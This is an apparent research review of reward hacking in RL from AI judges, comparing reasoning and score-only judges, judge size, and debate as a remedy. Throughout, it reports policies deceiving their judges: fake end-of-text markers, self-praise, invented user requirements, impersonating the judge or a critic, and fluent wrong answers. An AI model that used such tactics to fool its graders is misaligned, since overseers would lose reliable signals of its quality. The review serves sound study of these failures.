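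The amount of reasoning also mattered. Judges trained on low-effort reasoning wrote 43 tokens on average, compared with 200 for medium effort and 982 for high effort. Policies earned high rewards sooner from the low-effort judge and exploited it more severely. But because gpt-oss-120b supplied the gold scores, some of the advantage of longer reasoning may come from copying that model's weaknesses more faithfully.

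The same contrast appeared when judges compared answers instead of grading them. An answer's reward was the share of the other seven answers in its group that it beat. Each group needed 28 comparisons rather than eight grades, and training took about six times as long, so Liu and colleagues tried this only with the Llama policy and judges of 8 billion parameters. The policy exploited the score-only judge, although that judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 90.0% of test pairs. The policy's gold score stayed high with the reasoning judge, which agreed on 94.8%.

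The policy again learned to deceive, by adding fake signs that the text had ended, praising itself repeatedly, and claiming the user had set extra requirements that its own answer met and a competing answer would not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real. The policy scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, nearly level with o3 on both. This exploit therefore carried over to technical questions much better than the refusals did.

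### How closely the score-only judges resemble distilled reward models

Like other distilled reward models, the score-only judges are open to copying errors and staleness. Unlike the usual design, they have no scalar head, so their reward could not exceed 9. Weighted grades still leave small differences for GRPO to act on near that limit.

These judges also received grading instructions along with each answer, so they may have kept some of a prompted judge's weakness to manipulative text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that policies exploit trained copies of a judge, but it can't show whether a copy with a scalar head would have taken longer to exploit.

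### The study in which the advantage reversed

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the advantage of reasoning reward models shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains on them. The claim comes from Raychev and colleagues' work on short stories, which supports a narrower version of it.

Raychev and colleagues' gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which had received more votes. It gave only a verdict, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled about 21,800 more pairs, which they used to train judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The score-only judges learned to predict the verdict directly, while the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for matching the gold evaluator's verdict.

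They trained the policy with online direct preference optimization. At each step, the policy writes two stories for a prompt and the judge picks one. The algorithm then makes the chosen story more likely and the other less likely, relative to a frozen reference model. To rank the checkpoints, they had the gold evaluator compare stories from different checkpoints and fitted Elo ratings to the results. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

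Reasoning judges were more accurate on the static test at every size, but score-only judges led to a higher peak rating in seven of eight settings.

| Policy | Judge | Lead of the score-only judge at the peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
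| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, which means the score-only judge's policy would win about 67% of comparisons. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty in the matches, not the variation between training runs, because each setting had one run per judge.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, by 130 points on average compared with 60 for score-only judges. In one run where the policy and the reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while the policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 with the reasoning judge and at step 450 with the score-only judge. These comparisons are by training step, and the surviving KL records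 are too incomplete to show whether the differences would hold at equal KL distance.

Even among reasoning judges, higher accuracy didn't reliably lead to a better policy. One judge had a static accuracy of 79.2% after 250 steps of its own training and 82.3% after 300 steps, but the 250-step version led to the better policy.

Raychev and colleagues use the training loss to show how this can happen. Let Δ be the policy's log-probability for the better story minus that for the worse one, measured relative to the reference model. With a correct label the loss is −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. A wrong label reverses the sign of Δ, and the gradient changes by

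β∇Δ.

The damage from an error therefore depends on how strongly the misjudged pair of stories can move the policy. A few consistent errors, such as always favouring a certain kind of opening, could do more harm than many errors that point in different directions. The judges' errors on the policies' stories were not measured, so this is only a possible explanation.

### Untuned judges as rewards

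Both studies also trained policies against Qwen3 models that had not been trained on labels for the task. These runs are the closest to using a prompted judge. Liu and colleagues used the untuned 4-billion-parameter model as a reasoning judge. Its scores for the policies rose quickly, but the grades from gpt-oss-120b improved very little. The gap may come partly from exploitation and partly from the two models preferring different answers from the start.

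Raychev and colleagues compared trained and untuned judges more fully, using 4-billion-parameter models for both the policy and the judge. The highest gold ratings, all on the same scale, were as follows.

| Judge | Trained on labels | Untuned |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only | 961 | 476 |
| Reasoning | 803 | 542 |

The judges in each row have the same size and output form, but only one was trained on the labels. This comes closer to isolating the effect of that training than most comparisons of prompted and distilled rewards do. The trained judges reached much higher peaks, and with score-only judges, the policy trained against the label-trained judge stayed ahead for the whole run.

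The result for reasoning judges depends on when training stops. By step 460 the policy with the trained judge had fallen from 803 to 501, while the policy with the untuned judge was at its highest point, 542. Ten steps earlier the policy with the trained judge was ahead, 577 to 414, so the two were roughly level around this stage of training. The trained judge helped its policy more at first, but the policy then lost most of that lead. The untuned judge gave a weak signal throughout, consistent with its static accuracy of only about 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

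Both comparisons favour the trained judges, because the gold evaluator also produced their labels. Both comparisons also use a small model as the prompted judge, whereas a developer would probably choose a much stronger one. Neither study trained a policy on a stronger prompted judge.

### Reconciling the two studies

The studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, because their reasoning judges were trained differently. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs on verdicts alone, as Liu and colleagues did in their runs without distilled reasoning, and policies exploited the judges in both cases. Raychev and colleagues could not distill reasoning from their gold evaluator, because it wrote none. They did try distilling it from Qwen3-32B into a 4-billion-parameter judge, but that judge's static accuracy reached only 64.7%, compared with 83.2% for GRPO, and they did not use it to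 train policies.

Run length may also matter. Raychev and colleagues' best score-only runs peaked between steps 420 and 460, at or near the end of training, so the runs would have ended before any later collapse like the one Liu and colleagues saw.

More troubling, each gold evaluator may have favoured judges that work as it does. The reasoning judges did better in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where the gold evaluator reasoned, and the score-only judges did better in Raychev and colleagues' experiments, where it gave only a verdict. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that fine-tuned judges fall back on their original models' preferences on unfamiliar text, and that score-only judges might share those preferences with a score-only gold evaluator.

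A small follow-up gives some reason to take the idea seriously. Qwen3-235B, a larger model that was not used in training, compared the best stories from policies trained on the two kinds of judge. It chose the score-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the score-only judge's best policy began with the same line, so high gold ratings did not rule out a stock formula there either.

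The best evidence that reasoning slows exploitation comes from judges that copied a stronger model's reasoning. That evidence depends on a gold evaluator that the policy eventually deceived. Scoring the policies from both studies with human raters, or with several unrelated models, would show how much of the advantage in each study was real.

Reasoning also takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues needed as many machines to run the reasoning judges as to train the policies, and they limited those judges to 8 billion parameters partly for that reason. A developer could use the same computation to run a larger score-only judge. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each kind of judge. Its rating peaked at 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter score-only judge and at 1507 with the best reasoning judge, though they did not match the two judges' computation.

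## Whether larger judges resist exploitation

Developers worried about exploitation can switch to a larger judge, and there are three arguments for doing so. Policies may take longer to exploit it, or they may end up fooling it less often. Or size may matter only relative to the policy, so that a judge resists exploitation as long as it is much more capable than the model it grades. If the third argument is right, developers would have to enlarge their judges every time their policies improved.

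### An experiment with twelve combinations

Wang designed his experiment to distinguish between these claims. He trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. After brief fine-tuning on 2,000 worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of held-out problems. In each GRPO step, the policy generated eight solutions to each of eight problems, with no KL penalty. The judge was asked whether each final answer was correct, without being shown a reference answer, and the reward was based on its odds of answering "Yes". Wang ran 12 combinations of policy and judge two to four times each, for a total of 42 runs.

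The fooled fraction, h, shows how far a judge has moved towards accepting every wrong answer. The Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters accepted 16% of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training and 47% in steps 101 to 150, so

h = (0.47 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) = 0.37.

The Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters went from 45% to 99%, which gives 0.98. The table also shows each judge's AUC before training. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and 0.5 is chance.

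| Policy | Judge | AUC | Onset (h = 0.3) | Plateau of h | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (33% at start) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | step 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | step 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | step 49 | 0.37 | 33% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | step 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | step 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| | OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | step 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
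| | OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | step 17 | 0.85 | 21% |
| 1.5B (61% at start) | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.702 | step 18 | 0.98 | 47% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.677 | step 17 | 0.97 | 43% |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.808 | step 23 | 0.65 | 59% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.873 | step 45 | 0.41 | 61% |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.697 | step 34 | 0.80 | 44% |

Training against the weaker judges lowered accuracy, while training against the strongest one left it unchanged. To check whether the policies could have learned anything in this setup, Wang also trained each of them twice with the answer key as the reward. After 150 steps, the larger policy had gained 5.4 percentage points on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller one had gained 2.2 points, which could be noise (−1.5 to 5.9). The judges therefore explain why the larger policy made no progress, but the smaller policy might not have improved much in so short a run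 under any reward.

Wang, the preprint's only author, designed the stages and checked the numbers that Claude Opus 5.5 computed. Each stage had a written plan before its runs began, and the paper lists every departure from those plans. However, Wang chose the plateau as a measure only after seeing the early results. The models are small, none of the judges reasons before answering, and all the results come from one task and one prompt.

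### Fluent wrong solutions

The policies fooled these judges with ordinary-looking mathematics. In one problem about three children's drawings, the larger policy correctly worked out that the children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

Wang and an AI agent read 220 accepted answers that the answer key had marked wrong. The first error was a wrong plan (such as a missing step or the wrong operation) in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. Most of the rest were correct or arguable. They found no trick phrases or strings of symbols. The answers weren't padded either, since accepted wrong answers were usually shorter than rejected ones.

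The starting policies already wrote solutions like these often, which helps explain why exploitation began within a few dozen steps. At the start, about 50 of the smaller policy's 64 answers per step were wrong. At the false-positive rates measured before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge would accept about 22 of them and the 7-billion-parameter judge about 8. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, no planted pattern spread when the judge initially rewarded fewer than 1.92 examples of it per step. The comparison is loose, because wrong solutions are not a single pattern and Wang's rewards were graded.

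It is also harder to train a judge to reject fluent errors than empty answers. A judge can learn to reject a lone symbol without any mathematical ability, but it has to detect the error to reject the sum of 31. A more capable judge should therefore help more against fluent errors than against symbols and stock phrases. This may explain why size mattered in Wang's experiment, even though Zhao and colleagues found that the largest Qwen2.5 judges accepted more empty answers than the mid-sized ones.

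Training against a stronger judge may leave a policy with errors that convince other judges too. Wang gave a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge had little effect on the Llama judge, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. Answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges had some effect, with fooled fractions between 0.07 and 0.36, although some of the answers collected against the largest judge were correct but had been marked wrong because of answer-key errors. A second judge from another family may therefore be a less useful check when the first judge is strong.

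### Whether policies exploit larger judges less deeply

The claim about depth has the best support when the judges compared belong to the same family. In all three of Wang's families, the larger judge had the lower plateau with the smaller policy. In the Qwen family, the plateau fell by 0.16 between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and by another 0.44 between 3 and 7 billion. It fell by 0.16 for Llama and by 0.14 for OLMo, whose interval reaches zero. The smaller and larger judges within the Llama and OLMo families also come from different releases, so only the Qwen series comes close to isolating size.

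Across model families, a judge's size predicts its resistance to exploitation poorly. With 7 to 8 billion parameters, the plateaus were 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo, so the OLMo judge did no better than a Qwen judge less than half its size. The judge's AUC was a better predictor. Its rank correlation with the plateau over the 12 combinations was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so policies fooled the more accurate judges less often. But AUC leaves much of the variation unexplained. With the smaller policy, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the larger Llama and OLMo judges had nearly equal AUCs, yet their plateaus ranged from 0.67 to 0.85.

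A developer can measure AUC before training, so Wang tested whether it could predict the plateaus. He fitted a line to the first eight combinations and applied it to three judges he had not yet trained against. The predictions were off by 0.095 on average and put the judges in the right order, although a random ordering of three would be right one time in six. The result applies only to judges that were not trained for the task. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier judged ordinary answers more accurately than the model it came from but was easier to exploit.

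Mahmoud and colleagues used much larger judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b checking each answer against a rubric. Three frontier models served as the gold evaluator. The table shows how often all three frontier models rejected a credit the policy had newly earned from its judge.

| Judge | Agreement with the frontier models, medicine and science | Rejected credits, medicine | Rejected credits, science |
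|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% and 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% and 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, showed the same difference. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b kept nearly all of its gain.

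These single runs compare a more accurate judge with a less accurate one, but OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o-mini, so the difference in size is unknown. Here too, accuracy is only loosely related to size. Of the other judges that Mahmoud and colleagues considered, gpt-oss-20b agreed with the frontier models on 90% of medical criteria, almost as often as the model six times its size. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62%, because it wrongly gave credit for 37% of all criteria.

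Even an accurate judge can't make up for a poor rubric. After the medical run with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the frontier models preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but the starting policy on 78% when they judged without it. The trained policy's answers covered more points but were less accurate and much wordier. The larger judge still reduced the harm. Without the rubric, the frontier models' overall rating fell by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.26 points in the run with GPT-4o-mini.

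Raychev and colleagues varied judge size more cleanly, but they measured how good the policy's stories became, which is only indirect evidence about exploitation. With score-only judges, a 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak gold rating of 1488 when the judge had 4 billion parameters, 1549 when it had 8 billion and 1719 when it had 14 billion. Larger judges therefore kept helping even when they were bigger than the policy. With reasoning judges, however, the peak fell from 1507 at 8 billion parameters to 1451 at 14 billion.

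Across all the settings tested, doubling the size of a score-only judge was associated with a gain of about 136 points in the average of a run's five best checkpoints, a lead that would win a policy about 69% of comparisons. The 136-point estimate comes from a line fitted to one run per setting. Wang notes that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, did not accept an earlier version of the paper.

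The trend may extend to image and video generation, where *RewardDance* (2025) reports less reward hacking as trained reward models grow from 1 to 26 billion parameters. But training can matter more than size. Lyu and colleagues found that policies exploited Qwen2.5-7B but never xVerify, a trained verifier with half a billion parameters.

### Whether larger judges hold out longer

Policies also tend to take longer to exploit larger judges, but this difference is less consistent. The smaller of Wang's policies began exploiting the Qwen judges at step 14 with 1.5 billion parameters, step 17 with 3 billion and step 49 with 7 billion. The difference between the first two is not clear. In the other two families, exploitation began only about four steps later against the larger judge. With the threshold at h = 0.5, only the increase from 3 to 7 billion parameters in the Qwen family had a clear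 effect.

The lower plateau explains some of that delay. A curve that levels off at 0.37 has covered four fifths of its rise when it reaches 0.3, while one that levels off at 0.98 has covered less than a third. Comparing each curve with its own final level is therefore fairer. Wang's results allow this comparison for 324 problems that both policies always got wrong before training.

| Qwen judge, 0.5B policy | h, steps 1–50 | h, steps 101–150 | Early level as a share of the later one |
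|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.66 | 0.98 | 67% |
| 3B | 0.49 | 0.83 | 59% |
| 7B | 0.12 | 0.37 | 32% |

By this measure, the largest judge slowed exploitation as well as limiting it. The pattern is similar but weaker for the larger policy, with shares of 59%, 53% and 38%. The delay is short in absolute terms, because 49 steps is only about 3,100 answers.

Trained judges show a similar tendency. Larger score-only judges delayed the decline in Liu and colleagues' runs but did not prevent it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, runs with larger reward models peaked at a greater KL distance. Raychev and colleagues' results are inconclusive because their runs with score-only judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters all peaked close to the end of training, leaving little room for a later peak with a larger judge.

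### Whether the judge's lead over the policy matters

The evidence for the third claim is weak and mixed. Wang calls this claim the gap account and traces it partly to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which Kenton and colleagues write that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. The alternative is that exploitation depends on the judge's own quality, regardless of which policy it grades.

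To compare the two accounts, Wang chose two pairs of combinations before he trained any policy against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which appears in both pairs. Later he put the judge's AUC, A, and the policy's initial accuracy, p, on the same scale and defined the capability gap as

ln(A / (1 − A)) − ln(p / (1 − p)).

For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the smaller policy, A is 0.844 and p is 0.33, which gives 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. In both pairs, the better judge had the smaller gap because it graded the stronger policy. All the judges in the table are Qwen2.5 models.

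| | Judge and policy | AUC | Gap | Onset, h = 0.3 | Onset, h = 0.5 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 3B judge, 0.5B policy | 0.844 | 2.40 | step 17 | step 26 | 0.82 |
| | 7B judge, 1.5B policy | 0.873 | 1.49 | step 45 | step 90 | 0.41 |
| Pair 2 | 1.5B judge, 0.5B policy | 0.740 | 1.76 | step 14 | step 19 | 0.98 |
| | 3B judge, 1.5B policy | 0.808 | 0.99 | step 23 | step 37 | 0.65 |

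In both pairs, the policy exploited the judge sooner and more deeply in the combination with the larger gap, which would not happen if the gap decided how long the judge lasted. KL distance gives the same result for the first pair. The smaller policy had moved 5.0 to 7.3 nats when exploitation began, compared with 13.5 to 15.8 nats for the larger policy in the two runs where Wang recorded it.

The pairs are evidence against the gap account but do not prove the alternative. In each pair, the combination that lasted longer had the better judge, but it also had the larger policy, and larger policies may exploit judges more slowly for some other reason. The full set of 12 combinations doesn't resolve this. For a given policy, the gap is a function of the judge's AUC minus a constant, so both measures rank the judges in the same order. The two rankings can differ only between combinations with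 different policies, and Wang had just two policies. The plateau was more closely related to AUC than to the gap, but the uncertainty interval for the difference includes zero.

Comparing the two policies under the same judge avoids part of this problem. Under the gap account, the larger policy should exploit the judge sooner because it has the smaller gap. But it took longer to reach the 0.3 threshold with three of the four judges used for both policies (17 steps versus 14, 23 versus 17 and 34 versus 19). With the fourth, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the onsets of 45 and 49 steps were too close to show a clear difference. The larger policy reached 0.5 much sooner with that judge, at about step 90 compared with an estimated 192, but 0.5 lies just above both plateaus there, so the crossing time depends largely on chance. The larger policy may start exploiting later because more of its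 honest attempts are correct, which leaves it less to gain from wrong ones.

Wang also tested a judge smaller than the policy, pairing Qwen3-0.6B with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The policy exploited this judge no sooner than it exploited the Qwen2.5 judge of its own size, and both plateaus were close to 1. But the smaller judge was not much weaker than the policy, solving 58.5% of the held-out problems itself compared with the policy's 61%, and it came from a different model family than the Qwen2.5 judge. Wang had first tried Qwen2.5-0.5B but dropped it because its AUC of 0.58 was below his minimum for a usable judge.

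Tests with larger policies mostly suggest that the gap between judge and policy matters little. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical run, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. As with the original 7-billion-parameter policy, the share of new credits that the frontier models rejected began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies gave better answers, but exploitation made up a similar share of their gains from training. The two policy sizes that Gao and colleagues tested also peaked at almost the same KL distance.

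The main evidence for the gap account comes from Raychev and colleagues' experiments with reasoning judges. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of training. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130. With score-only judges, though, the largest policy peaked late and reached the highest rating of all.

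The same split appears when the policy and judge share a fixed total of 12 billion parameters. With a score-only judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 1645 over the policy's five best checkpoints, against 1513 when the sizes were swapped. With a reasoning judge, the pairing with the larger judge did better (1488 against 1402).

The most important case for the gap account is a policy that is clearly better at the task than its judge. Wang reports that Kenton and colleagues trained a policy in that position and found that weakening the judge further sped up exploitation. But weakening a judge lowers its quality and also widens the policy's lead, so both accounts predict that result. Separating them would require an experiment that keeps one judge and trains policies ranging from much weaker than the judge to much stronger.

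## Whether a judge's weakness to manipulation outweighs its better generalization

A prompted judge may rank ordinary answers well on subjects missing from a distilled reward model's labels, yet accept an answer consisting of a single symbol that the reward model would reject. Whether the judge's weakness does more damage than the reward model's depends partly on whether the judge generalizes better, which not every judge does, and on how often the policy writes text that the judge wrongly accepts.

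### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar answers

To measure generalization, researchers train a reward model on one collection of answer pairs and test it on another. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) reports that an untrained judge generalized much better than a scalar reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the scalar model was the same model after training on mathematics, coding and logic problems. The scalar model picked the better answer in about 94% of held-out pairs from the training collection, compared with 68.8% for the judge. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, a separate benchmark, the scalar model did worse than guessing, while the judge reached 76.6%.

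Broader training data removed most of this advantage. The models trained on 61,000 pairs of answers to general instructions scored around 73% to 74% on familiar pairs, against 67.8% for the untrained judge. On RewardBench, the best model trained without reasoning scored 78.9%, and the paper gives both 75.2% and 77.8% for the untrained judge. The judge also had to write out its reasoning to do this well. When it gave only a verdict, it scored 52.3% on the familiar pairs and 60.6% on RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%.

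*Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with the same Llama model and only about 6,000 training pairs. The table shows how often each version picked the better answer.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | HelpSteer2 (familiar) | HelpSteer3 (somewhat different) | RewardBench (unfamiliar) | RM-Bench (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, reasons first | 67.5% | 65.3% | 71.0% | 63.8% |
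| Scalar reward model | 75.6% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 68.3% |
| Trained judge, short reasoning | 81.0% | 72.0% | 80.8% | 67.8% |
| Trained judge, long reasoning | 81.5% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 75.1% |

Here the untrained judge did worse than the scalar model on all four sets. The gap narrowed from 8.1 points on familiar pairs to 4.5 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model detects subtle errors and ignores style. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, the untrained judge was right only 45.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for the scalar model. The judge with both training and long reasoning had the clear advantage on unfamiliar answers. Developers can give a distilled reward model the same advantage by keeping it as a text generator.

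Like Raychev and colleagues' runs with untuned judges, these tests are somewhat unfair to prompted judges because the judge they use is small. They also favor the scalar models, whose labels did not come from that judge. A model distilled from it would have learned from labels that were wrong about a third of the time.

An unfamiliar answer differs from one that a policy has optimized to score well. Mahan and colleagues left resistance to reward hacking for future work, but one of their examples shows how an ordinary error could become an exploit. When a user asked for two animals that live in the ocean, the untrained judge preferred an answer that named three because it was more detailed, while a trained reasoning judge chose the answer that named two. A policy could learn to exploit that preference for detail on almost any prompt.

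### From better rankings to better policies

A judge's higher accuracy on answer pairs helps only if it carries over when the judge supplies the reward. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar model and a reasoning judge on the same labels, both starting from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The reasoning judge ranked answers much better on RM-Bench and on JudgeBench, another set of answer pairs. But most of that advantage disappeared when each supplied the reward for a policy.

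One proposed explanation for the judge's weakness is how developers usually turn a comparison into a score. The judge compares the policy's output with a reference answer, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the token that names the policy's output as better. Once the judge has written out its reasoning, that probability tends to end up close to 0 or 1, so a slightly better output and a far better one earn nearly the same reward. The remaining differences in reward may reflect the judge's confidence more than the quality of the output.

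Their remedy compares the policy's outputs with each other and rewards each one for the number of others it beats. This raised the policy's score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, from 35.8% with the usual token probabilities to 41.3%. So the usual scoring had lost some of the benefit of the judge's better rankings. But AlpacaEval 2 is also judged by a language model, so errors that the two judges share could explain part of the gain.

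Hong and colleagues' policies show a similar loss. On AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, the starting policy scored 24.5%, the policy trained with the scalar model scored 27.5%, and the policies trained with short-reasoning judges scored about 32%. Long-reasoning judges led by about seven points on RM-Bench, but the policies trained with them did no better on AlpacaEval 2. Hong and colleagues point out that the two kinds of trained judge were almost equally accurate (64.4% and 65.0%) on answers from the collection that the policy's prompts came from. The scalar model's policy was also trained with a different method, so its lower score can't be attributed to the reward alone.

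### The trade-off in numbers

In this invented example, a judge generalizes better than a reward model but has one serious weakness. The policy writes 256 outputs per step, and 60% of them, about 154, are wrong. The judge and the reward model either accept or reject each output, and both accept every correct one. The judge accepts 5% of ordinary wrong answers and the reward model 15%, so the judge wrongly rewards about 7.7 outputs per step and the reward model about 23.

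Now add a manipulative pattern that the judge accepts 85% of the time and the reward model always rejects. If the policy produces it once in 100,000 outputs, the judge rewards it

256 × 0.00001 × 0.85 = 0.0022

times per step, so the first reward arrives after about 460 steps on average. If the policy produces it once in 100 outputs, the judge rewards it about twice per step from the start.

| Outputs with the pattern | Rewards per step | Average wait for the first reward | Rewards in 300 steps at the starting rate |
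|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.002 | 460 steps | 0.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.22 | 5 steps | 65 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.2 | less than a step | 650 |

By this count the judge seems better in every row. Even when the pattern appears in one output in 100, the judge makes 7.7 ordinary errors and gives 2.2 manipulated verdicts, a total of 9.9 mistakes compared with the reward model's 23. The judge would make as many mistakes as the reward model only if the pattern made up about 7% of outputs.

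The count is misleading because the two kinds of mistake affect training differently. The judge accepts 43% of all outputs at the start, and the reward model 49%. Under GRPO, an ordinary wrong answer therefore has an average advantage of about −0.77 with the judge and −0.68 with the reward model, so both discourage wrong answers, the judge slightly more. The manipulative pattern has an average advantage of +0.85 with the judge, so training makes it more common. If its share doubled six times from 1%, it would make up 64% of outputs, and the judge would reward about 139 worthless outputs per step.

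Whether this happens before training ends depends on the pattern's starting rate. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, patterns took hold after the judge had rewarded them between 234 and 804 times. Based on their fitted relation between exposure and onset, a pattern that starts at 1 in 100 would take over at about step 130, and one that starts at 1 in 100,000 at about step 129,000. The second figure is extrapolated far beyond their data and may be much too high. If the rarer pattern's share doubled at a steady rate once the judge had rewarded it, it would need 16 doublings to reach 64%, while the more common pattern would need six.

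A run of 300 steps with 256 outputs per step would have only about a 48% chance of rewarding the rare manipulative pattern even once. With 8,192 outputs per step, the average wait falls from 460 steps to 14, so the number of scored outputs matters more than the number of steps. In a short run with a policy that almost never writes manipulative text, the judge's better accuracy on ordinary answers therefore outweighs its weakness to manipulation. The balance shifts towards the reward model in long runs, or when the policy has already learned the pattern from its fine-tuning data.

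The example makes both rewards look too reliable because it assumes that their ordinary false-positive rates stay constant. In Wang's runs, these rates rose from 16–56% to 47–99%, so good initial generalization gives only limited protection, even against fluent mistakes.

### A single policy against a weaker judge

The example treats the starting rate as fixed, but a capable policy can start writing manipulative text without anyone planting it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a policy roughly comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The policy solved difficult competition-style mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its answers without a reference answer. The judge reasoned before each verdict, and the reward was the share of eight separate verdicts that accepted the answer. The researchers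 measured true accuracy with an answer key, which did not affect the reward.

The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training the policy was better at the task than its judge. In all three runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then declined. The judge also became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

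The policy learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or as a critic. It also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of outputs by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all by 60%. Kenton and colleagues report progress only as a share of the run, so the number of steps this took can't be compared with other experiments. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although its weights never changed.

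Another result suggests why such exploits spread so easily. The policy scored much better on training problems than on new ones when the answer key was the reward, but the gap was smaller when the judge was. Cutting the training set to a fifth of its size widened the gap further with the answer key, but only a little with the judge. Kenton and colleagues' intuition is that the same error in a judge may be exploitable on every problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. A policy that learns to impersonate the judge on a few problems can do the same on all the others.

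The single policy exploited the judge sooner when the judge's hidden reasoning was turned off and its visible reply was limited to fewer than fifty words. Because the judge's weights stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that the ability to reason at length delays exploitation of a prompted judge, though the experiment does not separate the effect of the hidden reasoning from that of the longer reply.

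### Adding a critic

Kenton and colleagues' main remedy was debate, in which a second participant argues against each answer before the judge decides. The same policy plays both roles, solving the problem as Alice and then critiquing the solution as Bob. The judge sees both the solution and the critique. If six of the eight verdicts accept Alice's answer, Alice earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25, so Bob gains by finding errors that the judge would miss. Developers can drop Bob after training.

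| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate thus recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the judge instead of the answer key, or (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6). The gain is only about two percentage points. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much of the run, which matters more in practice because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

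Part of this stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A single-policy run at the same reduced rate would show how much of the delay came from the critic. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is too confident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

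A critic helped more when the judge was weak. With the weakened judge, debate kept accuracy higher than training without a critic, and letting Alice reply to Bob's critique raised it further, nearly to the level of ordinary debate with the full-strength judge. The reply made no difference with the full-strength judge.

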